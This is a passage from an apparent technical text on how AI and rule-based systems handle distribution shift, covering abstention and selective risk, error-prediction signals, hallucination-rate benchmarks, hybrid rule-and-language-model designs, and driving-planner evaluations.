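With these settings, the method cannot guarantee any message's answer against more than six replaced words. Keeping fewer words in each copy would extend the guarantee, but the model would see less of each message and make more mistakes on ordinary ones. The method also has to run the model many times per message. It certifies only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer to the original message can be certified too.

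The proof doesn't cover an attacker who adds words, as prompt injection usually does, and it applies to a vote between two labels, not an agent's long series of actions. Developers can instead guarantee limits on an agent's actions by putting a conventional program between the model and the outside world. If that program can pay only accounts the customer has approved in advance, and it has no bugs, no hidden instruction can send money to a stranger. The model could still pay the wrong approved account, or give the customer a false summary of the letter.

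## Recognising cases beyond the system's competence

A wrong answer that looks normal can do more harm than no answer, because nobody has a reason to check it. If a laboratory's program reports no result for a blood sample, a technician can repeat the test by hand, but if it reports "negative" for an infected patient, the patient goes home untreated. MYCIN printed "unrecognized response" for a new bacterium, so the physician knew to look elsewhere, but its prescription for cholera looked ordinary, and the physician had no sign that the case was beyond the system's competence.

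Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, instead of guessing. Abstaining lowers a system's coverage but can also lower its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers. If g(x) is 1 when the system answers input x and 0 when it abstains, and the loss ℓ is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

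Suppose the laboratory compares two programs on 1,000 samples. Program A answers every time and is right in 90% of cases. Program B would be right in only 85% if it answered every time, but it declines to answer for the 200 samples where its confidence is lowest, including 120 of the 150 it would have got wrong.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples answered | 1,000 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 30 |
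| Selective risk | 10% | 3.75% |
| Samples left for technicians | 0 | 200 |

If the technicians get 95% of their 200 samples right, they add 10 errors. The laboratory then makes 40 errors with program B and 100 with program A, although A is the more accurate program.

This works only because B declines samples it is likely to get wrong. If it declined 200 samples at random, about 120 errors would remain among the other 800, and its selective risk would stay at 15%. Abstention therefore needs a signal that separates likely errors from likely successes, even after a distribution shift.

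### Failed matches and unusual combinations of rules

When no rule matches a case, a rule-based system has a signal that the case may be beyond its competence. This signal needs no training data or extra computation, but it is crude. It can flag easy cases, as when the Boston rules for blood-clot symptoms found no match for "black and blue area", which any nurse would recognise as a bruise. It also misses every case in which a rule matches wrongly, such as a new species of bacterium that meets all the conditions for bacteroides.

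Dazeley and Kang tried to catch some of these wrong matches in systems that use ripple-down rules (*Detecting the Knowledge Frontier*, *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*). The rules form a tree. A case starts at the top and moves down to every rule whose condition it satisfies, and the last rule on each path supplies a conclusion. An expert who finds a wrong conclusion adds a rule at that point, using features that distinguish the new case from earlier ones. Repairs are easy, but an expert has to check every case to find the few that need one.

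Dazeley and Kang connected the tree to a small neural network. The network's inputs show which rules or conclusions a case has reached. Its output is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a low score triggers a warning. If the expert leaves a conclusion unchanged, the network learns to give that combination of rules a higher score. If the expert corrects the conclusion, the network adds a unit for the corrected combination and starts it at maximum confidence, since the expert has just approved it.

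A case can therefore trigger a warning even when rules match it. This might help with cases like McCarthy's male patient with a culture of amniotic fluid, because rules about male patients and rules about amniotic fluid would each have matched many earlier cases, but never the same one.

The test used randomly generated cases and a simulated expert, a program with random weights for how much each attribute counted towards each class. The expert checked every case, with or without a warning. The network warned about 97.73% of the errors, and false warnings fell to 6.8% after 5,000 cases. Dazeley and Kang call the results preliminary and recommend tests with real users and established datasets.

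They also describe a 1996 forerunner by Compton and colleagues, which stored every case and gave a warning when a new one differed enough from all earlier cases on the same path. On the best of three datasets, where 2.6% of conclusions were wrong, it flagged 17% of cases and caught about 92% of the errors. Per 1,000 cases, that is 170 warnings, which cover 24 of the 26 errors. If an expert checked only the flagged cases, two errors would remain among the other 830, so selective risk (the error rate among unflagged cases) would be about 0.25%, down from 2.6% without flagging. About six out of seven warnings would be false, but the expert would have 830 fewer cases to check.

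Neither result shows that the warnings would work under every kind of shift. Dazeley and Kang assumed that the simulated expert's judgements never changed, which rules out concept shift. If a new law changes the right conclusion for a familiar case, the case still reaches a familiar combination of rules, so nothing lowers the network's confidence. The new bacterium would also go undetected if it reached exactly the rules that a bacteroides reaches. The 1996 method had an advantage here because it compared the cases themselves, so it could detect an unusual value that no rule tested, provided somebody had recorded that value.

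### Confidence scores, repeated answers and internal signals

A language model has no equivalent of a failed match, but developers can turn its token probabilities into a confidence score. A common version averages their logarithms over the n tokens of the answer:

confidence = (1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier text)

A developer can set a threshold and have the system decline to answer whenever its confidence score falls below it. One weakness is that the score measures how likely the wording is. If a correct answer can be phrased in twenty good ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. Confidence scores are therefore better suited to multiple-choice questions than to open-ended ones.

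Another signal is agreement across repeated samples. Since a model's answers to the same question can vary, a program can ask it ten times and count how many answers have the same meaning. If the model is making up a date, it will often produce several different ones. Differences in wording don't affect the count, but the method takes ten times as much computation and can't detect an error the model makes consistently. After an election, a model with old training data may name the former prime minister as the current one all ten times. Agreement is therefore likely to help least with concept shift.

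Researchers can also use a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, to predict whether its answer will be right. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from prompts the model answered correctly and prompts it answered incorrectly. The probe takes little compute to run and can flag a likely error before the model has written anything.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared confidence scores and probes with a new method, counterfactual simulation. They reasoned that a signal will remain reliable under a shift only if it comes from the activations the model uses to reach its answer.

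For example, in one task the model must judge whether an item's price falls between two amounts. It has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and earlier research had located where the model represents these intermediate results. Counterfactual simulation copies an intermediate result from a new prompt into the model's processing of other prompts, which it is known to answer correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the copied result implies, it has probably handled the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer to that prompt is probably right.

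Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The table shows how well each signal separated right from wrong answers before and after a shift. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and change | Confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
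|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range; new currency format | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Choosing the right name to complete a sentence; names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions; distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction; instruction reworded | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

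The probe performed very well on the price task until the currency format changed, after which it was only slightly better than guessing. The model's own accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%. The probe had apparently learned cues that accompanied right answers in the original format, just as language models sometimes rely on surface cues. A developer who had tested the probe only on familiar prompts would have trusted it and had no warning that it would fail.

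Confidence scores performed unpredictably. A version that used only the answer's tokens scored 0.93 on the instruction task when prompts became longer, but 0.49, no better than chance, when the instruction was reworded. Adjusting the scores to work well on familiar data did not reliably help on shifted data. On a factual task, confidence scores predicted errors only slightly better in larger Llama models, up to 70 billion parameters.

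Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts that Huang and colleagues tested. This is good evidence that a signal can survive a shift, but the method is hard to use because someone must first know, at least roughly, how the model solves the task. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from algebra to international law, the researchers could use only the format the questions share, and the method had no advantage on familiar questions. It also requires many extra runs per answer and access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial models don't normally have.

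A signal that still ranks answers well after a shift can leave selective risk, the error rate among the answers the system gives, higher than intended. Suppose the developer sets the threshold so that, on familiar questions, 2% of the answers above it are wrong. If a shift makes errors more common overall, the error rate above the threshold will usually rise too, so the developer has to check the threshold on new cases.

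### How often current models guess

Someone who uses a commercial model mostly depends on whether the model itself declines. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions),

so it counts guesses among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Lucky guesses don't count, because they are correct answers.

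Artificial Analysis reported the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as 59% in a 17 November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. That would be its selective risk, which is much lower for these models because they answer many questions correctly. The firm also publishes an overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. From the scores, rates and accuracies in the October post, it is possible to estimate what each model did with 100 questions:

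| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have answered at least as many questions correctly as Opus 5.5. Its selective risk was therefore no more than about 24%.

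The four large language models guessed at rates from 4% to 59% on the same kind of test, taken within a few weeks of each other, so it is hard to defend any general claim that language models guess when they don't know. How often a model guesses probably depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and a company that needs a cautious model can choose one. Newer models don't always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was nine points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and Carbon's was seven points higher than that of Argon, which came out a month earlier.

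The exact figures depend on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from the end of September, gave Argon a rate of 15% on an earlier version of AA-Omniscience. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. On the new version, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may have affected Argon more, because a model that rarely guesses makes few errors, so a handful of good answers marked as wrong would noticeably raise its rate.

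AA-Omniscience also tests only one kind of limit, gaps in factual knowledge. A model that declines to answer a question about an obscure treaty may still confidently apply a tax rule that changed last month, because it learned the old rule in training. A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that a model will detect concept shift.

### The cost of declining too often

A hallucination rate means little without the share of questions that the model answers correctly, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier results page from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

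Because of its caution, Argon answered only 50% of questions correctly in the September test, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 55% for Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its overall score was still almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's, 42 to 43, because GPT-6 Astra also gave many more wrong answers.

Whether to answer depends on what each outcome costs. If a wrong answer costs w, passing the case to a person costs c, and the answer is right with probability p, then answering is cheaper on average when

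(1 − p) × w < c, or p > 1 − c/w.

If a technician's check costs £5 and a wrong result costs £100, the laboratory's program should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. The AA-Omniscience score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. On a test that counts only right answers, a guess can never lower the score, so models trained to do well on such tests will tend to decline seldom. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes both accuracy and avoiding hallucinations in version 5 of its broader Intelligence Index, released in October, but gives accuracy twice the weight.

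The same reasoning applies to the choice between models. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gave about ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones. Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could easily be true for questions about drug doses, but probably not for a pub quiz.

Distribution shift can also make the review of each referred case slower and less careful. In the earlier clinic example, the number of unanswered cases rose from 50 to 400 per 1,000 patients. Staff who could comfortably check 50 might fall behind with 400, and sick patients would wait longer for a result. Staff might also start approving cases without reading them properly, and would then be guessing at the cases the program had declined to answer.

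## Repairing rules and combining them with language models

A program that declines a case can pass it to another program instead of to a person. A bank could keep its rules for the purchases they cover and use a language model for the rest. This combination is called a hybrid system. The bank could also repair its rules, as DEC did with XCON for years.

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe thirteen ways to combine language models with rules. Three are especially relevant to distribution shift. A model can translate free text for a rule engine, rules can answer first and leave the rest to a model, or rules can check a model's proposals. Each design removes some errors and adds others. They also report tasks on which a model alone did as well as a hybrid or better.

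### A model translates for a rule engine

Suppose a customer writes to the bank, "Off to Lisbon tomorrow, back Friday." The bank's first rule depends on whether the customer has filed a travel notice, but the engine can't read the message. A hybrid could handle it in four steps:

1. A program sends the message to a language model, with a list of the terms that the engine accepts.
2. The model returns a statement in those terms, such as a travel notice for Portugal until Friday, and quotes the words that support it.
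3. A conventional program checks the format of the statement and whether the quoted words occur in the message.
4. If both checks succeed, the engine adds the notice to its facts and applies the rules as usual.

This removes many errors caused by unfamiliar wording, as when GPT-4o supplied standard terms to the rules for left-right errors. But it adds translation errors. If a customer writes "We were off to Lisbon tomorrow, but the trip is cancelled", the model might still record a travel notice. The quotation check would pass because the message contains the words "off to Lisbon tomorrow". The engine would then approve a thief's purchase in Lisbon, and an auditor would see only that the rule was applied correctly.

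The model in this design also can't pass the engine anything it has no term for. If a customer describes a new kind of fraud, the model has to leave it out or choose the nearest term, so a person still has to extend the rules.

Rewording a text can change its translation even if the meaning stays the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested models that translate mathematical proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, produced fully correct translations for 17.2% to 22.5% of the problems in one benchmark, depending on the style of the text. A much smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, scored 1.2% with the original wording and 12.7% with one paraphrase.

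Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, compared this design with models that reasoned in ordinary language. In the hybrid design, a model translated a short text and a question into formal logic, and a theorem prover worked out the answer. The researchers inserted up to four irrelevant sentences into the text, or negated a premise so that it contradicted common sense, for example by saying that all men are immortal.

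The irrelevant sentences especially harmed the hybrid. A model that answers in ordinary language can ignore a sentence about the distance to a village, but a model that translates the problem for a prover may try to formalise that sentence, which is hard to do in the logic the prover accepts. The negated premises harmed every approach. A prover has no background knowledge about mortality, but it can only use the premises the model gives it.

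Sending error messages back to the model reduced syntax errors but did not improve overall accuracy, so many of the corrected translations must have run and still given the wrong answer. This can make the system worse for a user, because a wrong answer is harder to notice than a syntax error.

### A robot with a symbolic parser

Robots have used a similar design to understand spoken commands. A symbolic parser uses a hand-written grammar to turn a sentence such as "put the mug left of the banana" into an action and its objects. The parser fails on "Can you, um, get mug, no, I mean glass" because no rule covers it.

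Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, compared using a language model to rewrite commands in simple English for the existing parser with replacing the parser with a model that produced the action and objects itself. The team expected rewriting to work at least as well as replacement, which would have made it the better choice because people can inspect the parser's grammar.

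The researchers started with 300 simple commands and statements that the robot's parser could handle. GPT-4 and speech software then varied them in seven ways, including politeness, slang, hesitations and speech-recognition errors. The team fine-tuned small Llama 2 models on about 22,000 of these variations and tested them on about 2,000 others. A second test used actions and properties that were absent from the training data. These are the results for the larger model, which also received a list of the robot's actions and properties:

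| | Translator with symbolic parser | Language model as parser |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar actions: usable output | 74% | 99.9% |
| Familiar actions: correct action | 73% | 98% |
| New actions: usable output | 35% | 100% |
| New actions: correct action | 0% | 23% |

Replacing the parser worked much better, but the two designs failed in different ways. On familiar actions, almost all the translator's failures were sentences that the parser rejected. When the parser accepted a sentence, the action was right about 98% of the time (0.727/0.742), as good as the other design. A robot could ask the speaker to rephrase the quarter of commands that the parser rejected.

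That signal became useless on new actions. The parser accepted 35% of the translations, all of which had the wrong action. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to rewrite commands as ones from its training data. The model that replaced the parser was no safer, since all of its output was in a valid format and 77% of it named the wrong action.

Listing the new actions in the prompt barely helped. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the versions tested had at most 7 billion parameters, so a current model might well use the list. Sarathy and colleagues also suggest restricting the model to permitted outputs. That would prevent output the parser can't read, but it could also turn some visible failures into valid commands for the wrong action.

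### Rules answer first and a model takes the rest

In this design, which Handschuh and colleagues call "Division by Competence", the engine tries every case first. If a rule applies, its answer is final. If none does, the program sends the case to a language model. The share correct follows the earlier formula for default answers, with the model in place of the default. If c is the share of cases the rules answer, r their accuracy on those cases, and m the model's accuracy on the rest, then:

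share correct = c × r + (1 − c) × m

Suppose the rules answer 90% of cases with 99% accuracy, and the model answers the rest with 93% accuracy. A shift then reduces the rules' coverage to 50% and their accuracy to 97%, while the model's accuracy falls to 90%.

| | Rules alone | Rules first, then the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1% | 0.891 + 0.1 × 0.93 = 98.4% |
| After the shift | 0.5 × 0.97 = 48.5% | 0.485 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 93.5% |

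The rules alone lose about 41 percentage points, while the hybrid loses only about 5 because the model answers most of the cases the rules no longer cover.

The formula also shows when using the model for everything would be better. If the model's accuracy on the cases that the rules answer is q, then the hybrid's advantage over the model alone is c × (r − q). After the shift, the rules get 97% of their half of the cases right. If the model would get 98% of those right, using the rules lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point. The rules may still be worth keeping because they cost less and are easier to audit.

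The calculation assumes that the rules match only cases to which they apply. Suppose the shift instead causes them to match a further 10% of all cases and answer them all wrongly. The model never receives those cases, so the share correct is 0.485 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 84.5%, nine percentage points lower than before. The rules' accuracy falls to about 81%, even though their coverage rises from 50% to 60%. A default answer has the same effect on a larger scale, because the model then receives no cases at all.

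Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the rules can decide. *SearchArt* (2026) uses a rules-first grader to train an AI agent that searches for information. The rules accept an answer that matches the reference, for example if the numbers agree or both list the same items. Otherwise they return "inconclusive", and a language model compares the answer with the reference. The rules never reject an answer, so an unfamiliar paraphrase or a second name for the same person only leads to an extra call to the model.

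The fallback can also fail. Handschuh and colleagues recommend recording four results separately: a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement, and a question the rules can't settle. If a hospital's program stored all of them as "no finding", staff could not tell whether the patient was healthy or the network had failed.

### Reports on blood clots in the lungs

In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested the rules-first design on 2,923 reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of a lung artery, usually by a blood clot. Doctors at 14 German hospitals wrote the reports using the same template, which has 14 fields, such as the clot's position and the strain on the heart. They could edit the text afterwards, so some fields no longer contained a permitted value.

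The rules accepted a field only if it matched a permitted value exactly and did not contradict the other fields. They flagged 1.9% of the fields as invalid, and the hybrid sent only those fields to a language model. The team tested 22 models, alone and in the hybrid, and asked eight radiologists to label the same reports.

| | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Eight radiologists | 0.92 | 99.5% |
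| Language models alone, median | 0.95 | 98.8% |
| Language models alone, two best | 0.98 | 99.4–99.5% |
| Rules first, then a language model, median | 0.99 | 99.8% |

The hybrid scored best and needed about 86% fewer calls to a language model. Its score fits the formula. The rules answered about 98.1% of the fields and the models typically recovered about 90% of the rest, which gives 0.981 × 1 + 0.019 × 0.90 ≈ 99.8%.

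But r equals 1 here because the study assumed that every value the rules accepted was correct. Two radiologists reviewed only the flagged fields. The hybrid therefore couldn't lose points on the accepted fields, while a language model lost points there whenever it disagreed with the rules.

To test this assumption, the team checked 400 accepted values against the radiologists' labels and found no errors by the rules. This result shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.75%. The hybrid led the best models by about 0.3 percentage points, so the scoring could still explain that lead. It is harder to explain the hybrid's lead of a full percentage point over a typical model by the scoring alone.

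The most common remaining error occurred when a field was too unclear or contradictory for even the radiologists to resolve. The model chose a value when it should have left the field as invalid. A rules-first hybrid sends its model the strangest cases, so the model also needs a way to decline to choose a value.

The study did not test a distribution shift, because all the reports used one template. If a new template used different wording, the rules would probably flag more fields, which the model could then handle. But if a new template kept the word "low" and applied it to a different range of clot sizes, the rules would still accept every "low" without passing it to the model.

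### A model proposes and rules check

A language model can also make the decision, subject to rules that can veto it. For example, a bank's model might read a complaint and propose a refund of £300. A conventional program then checks that the customer made the payment, that nobody has refunded it already and that the amount is within the limit. If a check fails, the program returns the reason to the model, which can try again a fixed number of times before the case goes to a person.

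Like the program that pays only approved accounts, this program blocks every proposal that violates a rule, provided it has the right facts. It can still approve a mistake that the rules permit, such as an undeserved refund. If the bank changes its refund limit and nobody updates the program, it will reject good proposals or approve bad ones, just as machine-checked plans fail when the description of the actions is out of date.

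*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such checks in simulated driving, although neither of the planners it combined was a language model. PDM-Closed uses hand-written rules, and FlowDrive* is mostly a neural network. At each step, each planner proposes a path for the car. A checking program predicts where the other road users will be over the next two seconds and rejects any path that would cause a collision. A scoring formula picks the better of the remaining paths, and if none remain, the car brakes hard.

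In 1,118 ordinary traffic scenarios, the combined system caused 40 collisions without the checks and 16 with them. With the same checks, one planner alone caused 15 collisions and the other 17, so combining them did not reduce collisions. Using both planners did improve the overall driving score, because one usually had an acceptable path when the other did not. The car had to make an emergency stop in 0.12% of time steps.

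Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. Ten came from faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that started just before an unavoidable crash, and two came from the way the simulator assigned blame. The other four involved noisy data or the checker's assumption that other road users keep a constant speed and direction. That assumption would fail more often if the car entered a city where drivers swerved or braked more often, and both planners' paths would go through the same faulty check.

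### Driving in rare situations

PDM-Closed, a rule-based driving planner, shows how much a repair can change the assessment of a rule-based system. It plans a route along the centre of the lanes and simulates 15 variations, using five speeds at each of three positions within the lane. It scores each one for safety, progress and comfort, then drives the best. It won a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a simulator that uses recordings of real traffic. It scores about 92 out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenarios, but it can't change lanes.

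*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced the interPlan benchmark to test rarer situations. Its 80 scenarios are modified nuPlan recordings, ten for each of eight types, such as an accident blocking the lane, a pedestrian stepping out by a bus, or a lane change in dense traffic. PDM-Closed's score dropped to 42, and it scored zero at accident sites. It still outscored all five learned planners in the comparison, the best of which scored 25.

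The team then built a hybrid. A language model received a description of the scene once a second and chose whether to follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake or stop. PDM-Closed worked out the exact path ten times a second. The hybrid scored 53 with Llama 7B but did worse with larger models, scoring 48 with Llama 13B and 40 with GPT-3.5. Language models that planned the path themselves scored only 16 to 22, so they needed the rules for precise steering.

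The higher score came with more collisions. In the 30 scenarios that called for a lane change, PDM-Closed never collided but also never reached the right lane. The Llama 7B hybrid reached it in 43% of them but collided in four (13%). Whether the hybrid's 53 is better than PDM-Closed's 42 depends on how heavily the score penalises a crash compared with a missed turning.

The language model may not account for all of the improvement. The hybrid gave PDM-Closed both the ability to change lanes and a model to decide when to do so, and the team did not test a version in which a simple rule chose among the same five manoeuvres. The closest comparison is an older rule-based planner that uses a lane-change rule called MOBIL. It reached the right lane in 52% of the scenarios, more often than the Llama 7B hybrid, but it collided in 20% and scored only 31 overall.

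### Repairing PDM-Closed

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, repaired the rules of PDM-Closed directly and called the new planner RAD. PDM-Closed chose which lanes to follow at the start of a drive and kept them throughout, whereas RAD chooses again at every step. RAD can use neighbouring lanes, including ones with oncoming traffic, and gets credit for moving closer to its destination. If something blocks the road, RAD temporarily reduces the penalties for leaving its side of the road. It also considers typical paths extracted from recordings of human drivers, so it is not purely hand-written.

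The same team built LAD, a planner based on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. LAD chooses from a fixed set of paths and can first write a few words about the situation. In the combined system, RAD-LAD, the rules score LAD's path along with variations of it and the rule-based candidates. The interPlan scores are:

| Planner | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 |
| PDM-Closed with Llama 7B | Hybrid | 53 |
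| Mosaic | Rules and a learned planner | 54 |
| RAD | Repaired rules | 72 |
| LAD | Small language model | 40 |
| RAD-LAD | Repaired rules and a small language model | 74 |

The repair added 30 points, nearly three times as many as Llama 7B did. Adding LAD to the repaired rules brought only two more. This is weak evidence that the language model helped, because a two-point lead could come from just two of the 80 scenarios. A planner gains 1.25 points when it goes from complete failure to a perfect score in one scenario.

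This makes it hard to blame PDM-Closed's low score on rules as such. Most of the loss came from missing abilities that other people could add with more rules and some recorded paths. Its developers left a note in the published code reminding themselves to find more conditions for replanning.

But the scores of 42 and 72 measure different things. PDM-Closed predates interPlan, so its 42 shows how the rules handled situations their developers had not planned for. Ghosh and colleagues knew the benchmark and tested some of their changes on interPlan scenarios outside the final test, so their 72 shows how well the rules worked after somebody had studied the failures. A car on the road before the repair would have used the original rules. Llama 7B received no training on driving, so its 53 is closer to a measure of unprepared performance, although the same team designed both the scenarios and the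 list of manoeuvres.

LAD's score is weak evidence of what larger language models could do, because Ghosh and colleagues chose a small one so that it could react quickly. It needs 43 milliseconds to produce a path, or about 100 if it also writes a few words. On another benchmark, showing it stationary objects such as barriers and cones raised its score by almost nine points, and training it on text about driving then added only about two more.

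### Tests built from one planner's failures

The other benchmark, Test14-Hard, is biased in favour of almost any rival of PDM-Closed. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) created it in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type on which it scored lowest.

Suppose planners A and B each fail in 20 of 100 scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 20 scenarios in which A failed, A succeeds in none and B in about 16. B appears far better, although the two are equally good. A modified version of A also has an unfair advantage, because the test includes the failures that the modification fixed but not any new ones it caused in the other 80 scenarios.

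RAD scored 80.5 on Test14-Hard, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. Scores on ordinary scenarios suggest that the repair did little harm there, with RAD at 92.3 and PDM-Closed at 92.1. Another table in the same paper lists PDM-Closed at 93.2, which would mean the repair lowered the score by about a point. The 92.1 figure is more likely to be right, since Le Large and colleagues also report it.

Ghosh and colleagues' claim that RAD halves the gap between PDM-Closed and human drivers on Test14-Hard is unreliable, because it seems to compare scores from two different simulations. The planners' scores come from a simulation in which other cars react. The human score of 85.96 matches the one that Cheng and colleagues report for a simulation in which other cars repeat their recorded movements. When other cars react, Cheng and colleagues report a score of only 68.8 for the recorded human drives,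 which is lower than both planners' scores.

Building a test from one planner's failures can also fill it with faulty scenarios. Hallgarten and colleagues found 51 ordinary nuPlan scenarios where PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of these, the simulation was at fault, for example because the car began off the road. In another eight, simulated drivers did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. A better planner could not have fixed most of these.

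The interPlan scenarios avoid this problem because people designed them. But the designers knew that PDM-Closed could not change lanes and included 30 scenarios that called for lane changes, so this one missing ability had a large effect on its score.

The simulator can also favour rules. Other cars in nuPlan follow a simple formula for keeping their distance, and PDM-Closed uses the same formula to plan its own speed. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these cars with more realistic ones, and the rule-based planners and a hybrid that relied on rules scored lower. Part of their lead over learned planners apparently came from the artificial traffic.

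### Situations that require understanding

Ghosh and colleagues argue that many "hard" scenarios only require better manoeuvring, and that language models should help more when a driver has to interpret what people mean. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such situations, including ones where a police officer directs traffic, where the car has to honk to make progress, and where it should not honk because the people in its way are medical staff.

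The starting point was IDM, a basic rule-based planner that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. In one version, Qwen3.6-27B, a language model much larger than LAD's, decided every two seconds whether to change lanes, honk or follow an officer's instruction. In another, the language model could also command the car to stop.

| Planner | Overall score (0–1) | Progress in general scenarios | Penalty in general scenarios |
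|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.353 | 0.580 | 0.574 |
| IDM with language model | 0.389 | 0.600 | 0.561 |
| IDM with language model that can stop the car | 0.309 | 0.395 | 0.146 |

The language model raised the overall score by 10%, mostly because the car honked when it needed to. The model hardly reduced the penalty for actions such as entering a forbidden area. The version that could stop the car reduced that penalty by about three quarters, but it stopped so often that it scored lower overall than the rules alone.

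The improvement may also be somewhat overstated, because the same language model controlled the other road users and may have interpreted their behaviour more easily than it would that of real people. The comparison did not include RAD, whose repairs would help the car get around an obstacle but do not cover police signals or honking. Someone would have to write those rules as well.

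## Defining robustness for general-purpose models

The meaning of robustness is much less clear for a language model than for a driving planner. A planner has one task, and the benchmark's designers decide in advance what counts as driving well, but people use a single language model to plan holidays, check contracts and write code.

The classical definition compares a system's average loss R under the conditions it was built for, P, with its loss in use, Q. Zhao writes this as

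R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where Δ(f) is the cost of moving from P to Q. A system is robust if Δ(f) is small. This works well for the programs that looked for left-right errors in Taiwan, because the researchers knew which reports they had used for development, and each report either contained an error or did not.

Every part of the formula is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Outsiders can't calculate R_P if they don't know what P was, and effective robustness has the same problem. There is also no single Q, because each use has its own. The loss is hard to define when many answers are acceptable. If a customer asks for a three-day plan for Lisbon, thousands of replies would be good, so there is no one correct y to compare a reply with.

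Somebody therefore has to judge the replies, and the choice of judge affects the result. Zhao describes the evaluation of a language model roughly as

Q_eval = Q_prompt × Q_format × Q_score,

where the factors stand for the prompts, their format and the way of scoring. A tester who replaces exact matching with a human rater, or the rater with another language model, has changed Q_eval even if every reply stays the same. A score that falls from 90 to 80 could then reflect a stricter judge and not a worse model. Zhao offers the formula only as a sketch. In practice the factors interact, for example if a judge prefers long replies and some prompts invite them.

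### Stability and correct sensitivity

One way around these problems is to compare a system's outputs with each other instead of with correct answers. A system is then robust if small changes to the input don't change its output. Testing for this doesn't require the training data or an answer key.

Robustness can't be defined as stability alone, since a program that gives the same answer to every message is perfectly stable. Suppose a customer writes to the bank, "Someone took my card in Lisbon", and the model blocks the card. It should also block the card if the customer writes "I've been robbed in Lisbon and my Visa's gone", but not if the message is "My husband took my card to Lisbon", even though that message shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does.

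A test therefore needs to include both kinds of change and measure two error rates, the share of irrelevant changes that alter the decision and the share of decisive changes that do not. A program that always blocks the card has an error rate of 0% on irrelevant changes and 100% on decisive ones. If more than two answers are possible, the tester also has to check that the new answer is right, because a model can respond to a decisive change by switching to a wrong answer.

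Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, mention a real case in which stability was a bad sign. Saliency maps are supposed to show which parts of an image determined a neural network's decision. Researchers found that some of these maps depended little on the details of the network, so they can't be good explanations of its decisions.

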